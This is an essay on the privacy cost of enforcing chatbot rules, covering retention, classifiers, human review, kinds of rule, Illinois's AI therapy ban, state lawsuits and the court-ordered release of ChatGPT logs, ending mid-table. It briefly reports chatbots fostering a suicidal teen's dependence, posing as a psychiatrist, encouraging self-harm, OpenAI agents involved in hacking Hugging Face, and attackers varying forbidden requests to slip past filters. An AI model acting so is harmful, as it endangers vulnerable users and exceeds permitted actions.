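# The privacy cost of enforcing rules on how AI may be used in conversation

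## What happens to a conversation with an AI, and what can a law regulate in it?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, while companion chatbots play the role of a friend or partner. Since 2025, legislators, especially in US states, have been writing rules on what chatbots may say and what people may use them for. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026.

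If a law forbids a chatbot to say something, the obvious evidence of a breach is the transcript, the stored record of what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other. But people tell chatbots things they tell few others. In a 2024 Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, 62 per cent of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot (cited by the law professor Christakis in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, 2026). How much privacy people lose when a rule is enforced depends partly on where their conversations already go and partly on what the rule forbids.

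### The path of a message

Suppose a teenager types a message to a chatbot about wanting to self-harm. The app encrypts the message, which hides it from anyone listening on the network, and sends it to the provider, the company that offers the chatbot. The provider's server must decrypt it, because the large language model that writes the reply works on readable text and needs more computing power than a phone has. In an ordinary cloud service, the operator "can, in principle, read everything" (Christakis and Swire, 2026). *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the paper quoted here, is about an exception, a WhatsApp mode Meta announced in May 2026 that runs the model inside sealed hardware.

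The model receives other text along with the new message. Language models are "stateless", meaning that they keep nothing of an exchange after producing a reply, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The app around the model provides what users experience as memory. It stores earlier prompts and replies, searches them for anything relevant to the new message, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Something the teenager wrote about school in March can therefore be part of that input in June. The provider may also log the intermediate reasoning that the model produces before its visible answer, so Zweifel-Keegan doubts that a privacy rule covering only "inputs" and "outputs" would apply to the whole record.

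The conversation is also examined by classifiers, software that sorts messages into categories such as "risk of self-harm" and "no risk". On Claude.ai, a small AI model scans active conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, including in fiction. When it finds any, Anthropic, Claude's developer, displays a banner that points to helplines. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a broader set of tools: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

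Warning signs of self-harm or violence are sometimes spread across several chats that each look harmless alone. To catch them, OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs that ChatGPT can take into account in a later, separate conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 39 per cent improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in the company's tests across multiple conversations. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, a good score that still leaves room for errors about the user. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" and gives no number of days. The improvement therefore depends on a second record about the user, which exists alongside the transcript.

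### Storage and human review

The provider keeps the transcript after the reply appears on the teenager's screen. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and apply to consumer accounts.

| Provider | Saved chat | After the user deletes it | Flagged or reviewed chat |
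|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it | Erased within 30 days, unless already separated from the account or needed for security or legal reasons | Longer if security or law requires; no fixed period |
| Anthropic | In the history until the user deletes it | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for law, disputes and policy violations | Flagged text up to 2 years; the classifier's scores up to 7 years |
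| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Copies that human reviewers have seen remain | Up to 3 years |

Temporary modes shorten these periods but don't eliminate them. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, Anthropic may store them for up to five years in de-identified form, meaning without the account details. The seven-year scores contain none of the user's words, but for five years after a conversation is deleted, they can still show that it was flagged.

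Providers also have their own safety reasons for storing more. Some Anthropic business customers had contracts under which the company kept nothing. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required even these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they want its most capable models. The company argues that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and that software cannot detect this pattern if it checks each request separately and keeps no record.

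Staff read a fraction of the conversations stored on company servers. OpenAI says authorised employees and contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs every access. Anthropic employees cannot open consumer chats by default, but may do so to enforce the company's usage policy or if the user consents when giving feedback. Google tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

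In February 2026, Christakis compared the published terms of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations. The providers rarely specify when a chat is selected for review, so users cannot tell whether theirs has been. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers receive them, and Anthropic removes the user ID before staff review chats to improve its models. These steps protect users only partly, because a teenager who names a school, a brother and a coach is recognisable even without an email address.

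### Four kinds of reader

"Reading" a conversation can mean at least four things. Software can examine every message, and the only consequence may be a banner. The provider's staff see far fewer conversations, mostly after a flag, but they understand and can remember what they read. A regulator or an auditor reads conversations to judge the provider, although the content is about the user. A court or a police force may be making a decision about the user, and can use the user's words against them.

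How much privacy a user loses therefore depends on who reads the conversation, how much they keep and for how long, and what they may do with it later. Suppose two providers run the same classifier on the teenager's message. One displays a helpline number and discards the result. The other stores the chat for two years and the score for seven, and allows a reviewer to alert the police. Nearly all of the difference for the teenager comes from what the providers do after the classifier runs.

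Even when only software reads conversations, it harms users if it makes them write less freely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that without privacy protections users would hold back from seeking help. This concern is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Christakis found no large, nationally representative study of what users believe happens to their chats after they send them.

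A provider can also pass on one fact from a conversation and withhold the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative in advance. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, a small team reviews the situation. If the team agrees, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, with no transcript. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get a similar alert, and they cannot open the chats either. Before either alert goes out, however, the provider's software and staff have to read the conversation.

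### Four routes out of the user's control

Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes four ways a stored conversation can reach people the user never chose to share it with.

The provider may refer a conversation to the police. OpenAI does so when the conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In one case, OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user's ChatGPT account. As Mother Jones (2026) recounts, company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Unwarranted referrals are harder to count, because the criteria, the number of referrals and the error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. In August 2025,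 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

The state may also compel disclosure. Under a policy that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). Most demands concern a known suspect, but Christakis expects the next dispute to be over the "reverse-prompt warrant", which would require a provider to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt. Police have already served search engines with similar warrants for keywords. An order to preserve data can also require a provider to keep conversations that users have deleted.

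The third route is litigation, which can expose the chats of people who have no part in the dispute. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over twenty million ChatGPT conversations. A person's chats can also be obtained in an ordinary divorce or employment case. The last route is a breach, in which an attacker or a misconfigured database exposes stored conversations.

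Christakis's legal premise is that a chatbot conversation is "an ordinary record", without the privilege that protects the same words in a lawyer's office. The EFF holds that the US Constitution still requires a warrant for chat logs, as it does for emails. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2026) adds that American courts have for over twenty years treated what people send to a website as "electronic communications", the term in the federal privacy statute. But a warrant requirement only restricts access by the police and does not affect the other three routes.

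Christakis sees retention, together with the memory and logging that make a chatbot useful, as the common cause of exposure through litigation, breaches and referral. This explanation fits litigation and breaches best, since both depend on stored text. Referral also requires a reader who notices something in the text. A law that leads providers to keep more text therefore creates different dangers for users than one that leads them to examine more of it, and some laws may do both.

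### Four kinds of rule

Legislators can intervene at different points along this path, and what counts as a breach changes with the point they choose.

A use rule limits what people or firms may use an AI system for. It might, for instance, forbid anyone to offer a chatbot as a therapist. The GUARD Act, a bill by US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban companion chatbots for minors. A provider can break a use rule, and so can a clinic that gives its patients a chatbot. If the legislature writes the rule to cover users, a user can break it too, and the transcript of what they confided to the chatbot then becomes evidence against them.

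Behaviour rules govern what a chatbot may say or do in a conversation. For example, a rule may forbid it from claiming to be a licensed doctor. If the chatbot breaks a rule, the provider is liable, because a program cannot pay a fine.

A detection duty requires a provider to notice certain things in conversations and respond to them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, New York's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have protocols for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation. A provider breaks such a duty if it has no protocol or, under stricter wording, if it misses a case it should have caught.

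A design mandate regulates a product's features, default settings, testing or documentation. The New York law also contains a design mandate, which requires the provider to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. This requirement applies whatever users type, so a provider that launches without the feature is bound to break the rule.

All four can address the same harm. Suppose the chatbot answers the teenager's message by encouraging the self-harm. If a use rule bars minors from companion chatbots, the provider broke it by letting the teenager in, whatever they talked about. The encouraging reply breaches a behaviour rule. The provider breaches a detection duty if the chatbot fails to recognise the message and offer a crisis line, even if its reply is kind. A design mandate might require the provider to test the chatbot before release on simulated teenagers in distress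 and correct any problems the tests reveal. Whether the provider ran those tests can be checked in its own records and does not depend on what this teenager wrote.

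## Must a rule on use lead to surveillance?

A provider's test records describe its product, but what a person uses a chatbot for is often visible only in the conversation. Some writers on AI policy have concluded from this that rules on use cannot work without mass surveillance.

### The 2024 exchange

In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (May 2024), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that rules based on "use" or "risk" sound friendly to markets but often reach much further than rules on a specific technology. He gave the EU's AI Act as an example. Hammond preferred to require safety tests and disclosures only from the leading AI labs, selected by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model.

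Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that to regulate use, a government has to check on everyone's use of everything, and that "the natural end result is universal surveillance". If the rule instead covers the technology, he argued, the lab or manufacturer can handle all the compliance and users stay free.

Dean Ball, another policy writer, quoted this passage in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, on his site Hyperdimensional, and called it a serious misunderstanding. Ball distinguished three approaches. Model-level regulation means official oversight and approval of the most advanced models. Use-level regulation means separate rules for AI in classrooms, police departments, insurance companies and so on. Conduct-level regulation, which Ball favours, relies on laws that apply whatever tool a person uses, such as laws against fraud.

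Ball's example of a bad use rule came from that day's launch of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold spoken conversations. In the demonstration, an OpenAI researcher showed the model his face through his phone's camera and asked it to guess how he was feeling, which it did. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asked whether ChatGPT had become unlawful in European schools and offices, where people may still lawfully infer a colleague's emotions from their face.

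The same ban covers both selling such a system and using one, and the two can leave different amounts of evidence. A company that sells emotion-reading cameras to schools leaves brochures, contracts and invoices, but a teacher who points a phone at a pupil and asks a general-purpose chatbot what the pupil is feeling leaves little beyond the chat.

In a comment under Ball's post, Hammond agreed that conduct rules would be better than the EU's approach, but said Ball had illustrated how broad use rules are. He added that conduct rules are still broader than a compute threshold, and have little bearing on the case for using a threshold to choose which labs to oversee.

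Ball's reply doesn't rebut the claim that use rules lead to surveillance, since he defends a different kind of law. It also doesn't explain why conduct rules would intrude less on privacy. When a swindler drafts letters with a chatbot, the police usually learn of it because a victim has lost money and complains. Less surveillance is needed here because a victim reports the crime, not because the law is technology-neutral. A technology-neutral law against private blasphemy would require as much eavesdropping as a law against blasphemous chats with an AI.

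### What supporters of use rules ask for

The venture capital firm a16z makes the best-known case for regulating use. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Despite the title, most of the essay is about enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade, which Ball would call conduct rules. Perault wants technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies, and doesn't propose monitoring users. The firm invests in technology startups, which Perault says would suffer most from rules on models.

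The academic paper *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends focusing regulation on use cases and impact ahead of technical specifications. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as a model. HIPAA covers one field of use and applies to patient data whatever software handles it. Its purpose is to restrict who sees patient records, so a rule of this kind can reduce how much private information is read.

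Other supporters of rules on use want records of what users do. A 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, calls for identity binding, which ties each action to a known person, and tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration. It limits both to high-risk uses. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) suggests that providers might look for unusual patterns of use and, for certain high-end access, check customers' identities as banks do. It concedes that such checks raise their own concerns.

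These proposals partly support Mowshowitz, although they fall well short of universal surveillance. Whether they stay limited depends on how a provider recognises a high-risk use. If the sensitive capability is a separate product, the provider can check the identities of only the customers who sign up for it. A general-purpose chatbot receives requests for recipes and for nerve agents through the same text box, so the provider has to examine both to tell them apart.

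A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would avoid this sorting by regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of regulating particular models or uses. An examiner could inspect a developer's procedures without asking what any customer typed. The proposal is meant to address the distinctive risks of the most advanced AI, not to be the only form of regulation. It would probably not cover a small company selling a therapy chatbot built on somebody else's model.

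### The argument step by step

Applied to conversations, the surveillance argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A breach of the rule consists of words in a conversation.
2. Only the transcript records those words.
3. Enforcement must find most breaches.
4. Therefore someone, or some software, must read most transcripts.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and how plausible each premise is depends on the rule.

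| Kind of rule | Does the breach consist of words in a chat? | Does only the transcript record it? | Must enforcement find most breaches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rule for sellers | Seldom; offering the service is enough | No; advertisements and contracts do too | No |
| Use rule for private users | Yes; the purpose shows in the words | Nearly always | Only if the law is to be more than a symbol |
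| Behaviour rule | Yes | Often not; a tester may get the same reply | Depends on how grave one breach is |
| Detection duty | Yes; the provider missed or mishandled a message | Mostly | The provider must look for every case in order to comply |
| Design mandate | No | No | No |
| Conduct rule, such as fraud law | Sometimes | Seldom; victims and payments are evidence too | No |

All three premises nearly hold for a detection duty and for a use rule that binds private users. They fail for design mandates and mostly fail for use rules that bind sellers. Mowshowitz's claim therefore describes use rules that bind private users well, but it is too broad as a claim about use rules in general.

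The premise about finding most breaches is the weakest, because few laws meet that standard. One of Hammond's own theses is that existing laws assume imperfect enforcement. Drivers exceed the speed limit every day, and the limit still slows traffic. But Hammond also warns that if AI makes monitoring cheap, every existing law will become stricter in practice unless legislators relax it. Some chatbot providers already run classifiers over active conversations. Once that software is in place, searching for one more kind of breach takes little extra work, and a legislature may start to demand a detection rate that nobody expected before.

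### Finding, proving and deterring

"Enforcement" covers three tasks that need different amounts of information. To find a breach, an agency needs a reason to suspect one, and a complaint or an advertisement can supply it. Proving a breach takes good evidence of that one case. If the evidence is a conversation, the user who complained can hand over a copy, and nobody has to open a stranger's chats. (The evidence in actual cases is the subject of the next section.)

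Deterrence depends on the size of the penalty as well as the chance of incurring it. Let *p* be the probability that a violation leads to a fine, *F* the fine and *G* the firm's gain from the violation. If the firm cares only about money, the fine deters it when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a violation earns a firm $1,000 and the fine is $10,000. The firm loses money on average if the chance of a fine exceeds 10 per cent. With a fine of $50,000, that threshold falls to 2 per cent. A legislature can therefore raise fines and accept a lower rate of detection, which requires less monitoring. But a firm with no assets can ignore any fine, and a very large penalty for a minor breach is unjust. This approach suits companies much better than private individuals.

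### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois has had a use rule that binds sellers since 1 August 2025. *Public Act 104-0054* forbids any individual, corporation or entity to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It does not make it an offence to seek help, and it does not require providers to monitor conversations.

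The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation may investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Its secretary, Mario Treto Jr., said enforcement would start with complaints and follow the department's existing process for reports about licensed and unlicensed professionals, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*.

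This process needs very little private information when a service is openly advertised. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that the app Ash was marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy". An investigator could save that page, confirm that people in Illinois can sign up, and ask the company which licensed professional conducts the sessions. Because advertising is itself a breach, the case doesn't depend on what the chatbot told anyone.

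The law also changed companies' behaviour quickly. Within days of the signing, Ash was blocking people in Illinois from setting up a profile. Another app, Earkick, had described its cartoon panda as "Your empathetic AI counselor", but by the end of September it had changed this to "chatbot for self care" (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*). Earkick had not restricted access in Illinois, and its chief executive found much of the law "very muddy".

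Earkick's new wording exposes a weakness in evidence from advertisements, since a company can quickly change its label without changing the conversations. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in the Daily Herald whether a website disclaimer would be enough to comply. The Act's ban on *providing* therapy suggests that it would not always be. When it isn't, the department has to show what the service does, and it can do much of this with its own test account. Pennsylvania did this under an old conduct rule, its medical licensing law. A state investigator posed as a patient and met a Character.AI chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*).

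Setting the fine may require more evidence. The Act ties the penalty to "the degree of harm", and proving that a chatbot harmed a particular patient may well involve that patient's conversations. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each customer counts as one, regulators can get the number from billing records. If a whole service counts as one, a company earning $1 million from it could pay $10,000 and carry on, and no amount of monitoring would make the fine a deterrent. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, doubts that the maximum fine is high enough but notes that some apps have already left the state.

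Another part of the Act bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. A therapist could break these rules without any advertisement revealing it, and the Act makes therapists' records and their communications with clients confidential. An investigator would have to rely on complaints, software contracts and the settings of the clinic's tools, or seek records under the state's mental health confidentiality law.

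Permitting AI therapy under supervision could cost patients more privacy than banning it. An Illinois bill would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres if the AI systems include real-time monitoring for crises, harmful content and therapeutic errors. Shastri reports that in the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from a Dartmouth College team, a human monitored every interaction and intervened when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. This is close to the universal reading that Mowshowitz feared, but it covers only patients who agreed to take part and has an obvious medical justification.

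*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois. The laws differ in what they forbid. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker, describes Tennessee's as a single sentence against advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Nevada forbids AI providers to claim that their systems are therapists or to offer systems "specifically programmed" to practise mental health care. A regulator can look for evidence of either breach in what the company publishes and builds.

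### A ban on private use

Suppose a state made it an offence for a resident to use any chatbot as a therapist. A woman going through a divorce opens ChatGPT and writes about her panic attacks. Nobody has advertised therapy to her, and she has no reason to report herself. Her subscription shows that she has an account, but she may also use it for recipes and tax questions, so only her messages would show that she used it as a therapist.

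Even reading a message might not show whether the rule applies to it. Illinois's definition of "therapeutic communication" includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. Without that limit, the definition would cover a kind reply to almost any unhappy message. Someone would have to read the surrounding conversation, and perhaps earlier ones, to decide whether the woman was seeking treatment or complaining about her husband.

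The state could wait for cases to surface through a seized phone or a vindictive spouse rather than monitor conversations. It would then punish a few people more or less at random and hardly affect the rest. To enforce the rule more consistently, it would need the provider to search everyone's conversations, and constitutional limits on such orders would apply.

The Illinois legislature avoided surveillance by leaving private use alone, so the ban protects fewer people. Gerke points out that patients can still turn to tools like ChatGPT for therapy-like conversations. The company behind Ash complained to blocked users in Illinois that the law shut out apps like Ash and left general chatbots "free to cause harm". Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support, and called it "a very human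 thing to do".

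## How are violations proved today?

A state that does not regulate private use of AI still needs evidence against companies that break its rules. In most cases so far, that evidence has come from people who volunteered it, from investigators' own tests, or from the company itself. The main exception is a copyright case in which a court required OpenAI to give its opponents millions of conversations from users who had no part in the case.

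### Transcripts from bereaved families

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. PolitiFact quotes transcripts that the family provided. Adam wrote to ChatGPT, "You're my only friend, to be honest," and added that his brother was friends only with what Adam showed him. The chatbot replied that it had seen "the darkest thoughts, the fear, the tenderness" and was still his friend.

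A transcript is the most exact evidence of what a chatbot told a particular person, and nobody had to search other users' chats to get this one. But Adam could not consent to its publication, and the quoted lines also reveal what he thought about his brother, who did not write them. The transcript does not establish whether the chatbot caused his death or how it talks to anyone else. Families choose which passages to publish, but the provider may hold the whole history and can respond with the parts they left out.

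Megan Garcia brought a similar case in 2024 against Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her complaint quoted his chats. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. A document on the Iowa Attorney General's website cites that order alongside press reports of other deaths. Officials can therefore build on one family's disclosure without obtaining any chats themselves.

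When a user is suspected of a crime, their chats can become evidence against the AI provider as well as the user. The Florida Attorney General reports that state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reviewing ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

### Test accounts

Investigators can also start their own conversations with a chatbot, as Pennsylvania's did by posing as a patient on Character.AI. This exposes only their own chats. Journalists use the same method. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, it cited an international study by the BBC and others that had asked several chatbots about world events. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the study found errors or misrepresented news in around 45 per cent of cases.

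A test proves how the product replied to particular messages on a particular day. If a law forbids a chatbot from ever claiming to have a medical licence, one such claim may be enough to prove a violation. But when the dispute is about what ordinary users encounter, the company will object that the tester provoked the reply.

The New York Times attached to its copyright complaint an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles. OpenAI objects that the newspaper manipulated its prompts in ways that real users don't. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it. An investigator who expects to go to court should therefore keep every prompt, including the ones that produced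 nothing.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these eight states share lawyers and long passages in their complaints, although each filed in its own courts.

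The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. This is a consumer deception claim, a conduct rule in the previous section's terms. Proving it starts with what the company told the public, and that evidence doesn't expose any user. The first footnote of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls. Florida also relies on LinkedIn advertisements that assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections". The other eight states point to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, and to an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research.

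To prove the assurances false, the states need evidence about the product. In the October complaints, they describe incidents of suicide, violence, delusion and dangerous medical advice, and argue that some safeguards are easy to get around. They cite whistleblowers who say that OpenAI repeatedly released models with too little testing. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents were involved in hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Although these cases are built on advertisements, Florida also uses a few transcripts of conversations between ChatGPT and children to show the harm, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a post in a lawyer's newsletter.

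A whistleblower can establish what managers knew, which is hard to learn even from many chats. But neither whistleblowers nor reported incidents show how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer, and OpenAI's reply suggests that the frequency will matter. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company described its protections for young users as "industry-leading" and added that "no system can be perfect". If OpenAI argues that failures are rare, the states may want to check that claim against a sample of real conversations.

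Other states are likely to bring similar cases. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's earlier chatbot complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws.

### Compulsory questions and internal documents

A regulator can also order a company to explain its practices. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers without first accusing anyone. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, lists Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI among the recipients. The FTC asked the companies how they make money from engagement, test for harm after release, protect children, store and delete user information,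 and support their public claims about safety.

The company writes the answers itself. They can show that it never tested a feature it advertised as safe, but not what its chatbot told a particular child. The question about harm after release can also reduce users' privacy indirectly, because a company that wants to count harmful replies has to examine real users' conversations. It may have done so before the FTC asked, or it may start doing so to have a better answer next time.

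A subpoena goes further because it can demand the underlying documents. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served one on OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena seeks documents on advertising, user engagement, the handling of consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies, according to *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

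When internal documents are used as evidence, staff are the main people who lose privacy. In the copyright litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). That is a serious intrusion, but it affects one executive who is directly involved in the company's decisions.

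### Complaint portals

New York will soon collect evidence from users under a new law on chatbots and minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law prohibits 12 categories of unsafe features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general's office will run a portal where residents can report unsafe conversations (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

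People who complain through a portal decide what to disclose, although a parent may decide for a child. Many similar complaints about one product can also help investigators decide where to use a test account. But a portal only receives reports of what somebody recognises as harmful. A teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot that claims to be human may not want to report it. At the signing, Hochul spoke of a 16-year-old who had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to harm himself.

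Vague rules make complaints harder to judge. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where the law draws the line between "ordinary conversational responsiveness" and prohibited behaviour. An official who receives a screenshot of one affectionate reply may have to ask for the rest of the conversation. Officials could also need the provider's logs to set the penalty. If each prohibited reply counts as a violation, complaints will reveal only some of the violations, and the full number is in the logs.

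### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They claim, among other things, that ChatGPT "regurgitates" their articles, or reproduces them word for word. Tests could show that this was possible, but the publishers wanted users' chats to learn how often it happened in practice.

The dispute over chat logs in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI first affected people who had deleted their chats. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep every chat, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise those that users wanted erased. OpenAI's later answers did not say whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to preserve all the chat logs it would otherwise delete, even where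 a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*Order*, 2025). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it fought this demand and has restored users' control.

The parties also argued over how many chats the publishers should get. OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers say they requested a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The 20 million chats were a random sample of consumer chats from between December 2022 and November 2024, and excluded those of business customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)).

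OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this and in November 2025 ordered it to produce all 20 million after de-identification. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that by the publishers' own account only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the chats, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, could support their claim. In a letter to the court, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduces in part, OpenAI compared the order to letting people who sue Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

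District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, holding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). He considered the privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case OpenAI had relied on, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning would apply to almost any stored chat, since using an ordinary chatbot requires disclosing the conversation to its provider. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case that requires a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

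OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search. The publishers allege that OpenAI repeatedly told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already built tools to do so. Their motion for sanctions was still pending in September 2026. Whether or not the allegation is true, a company that searches its own records for a plaintiff needs a way to show that it searched honestly.

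De-identification caused another dispute. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", according to the hearing transcript that the News Plaintiffs quote, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. The publishers complain that this version still masks some of their own names and web addresses, which they need in order to search it. Software that removes every name will also remove evidence, so a version that keeps the evidence will probably contain some clues to users' identities. The court therefore also depends on access controls, which OpenAI says are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

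In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, bringing the total to 108 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her order to produce "the reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs" and to agree on a way of de-identifying them. Christakis describes the demand as growing to "a further 108 million de-identified conversations in all", but that total includes the first 20 million, which his wording could be read to exclude. The 88 million chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter against regurgitation. The publishers say that OpenAI had gathered 78 million of them by June 2023 for its own evaluations.

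OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, filed in September 2026, compares what experts found in users' chats with test results. The figures below are OpenAI's account of both sides' work.

| Evidence | Amount examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' chats, searched by OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 cases of word-for-word copying |
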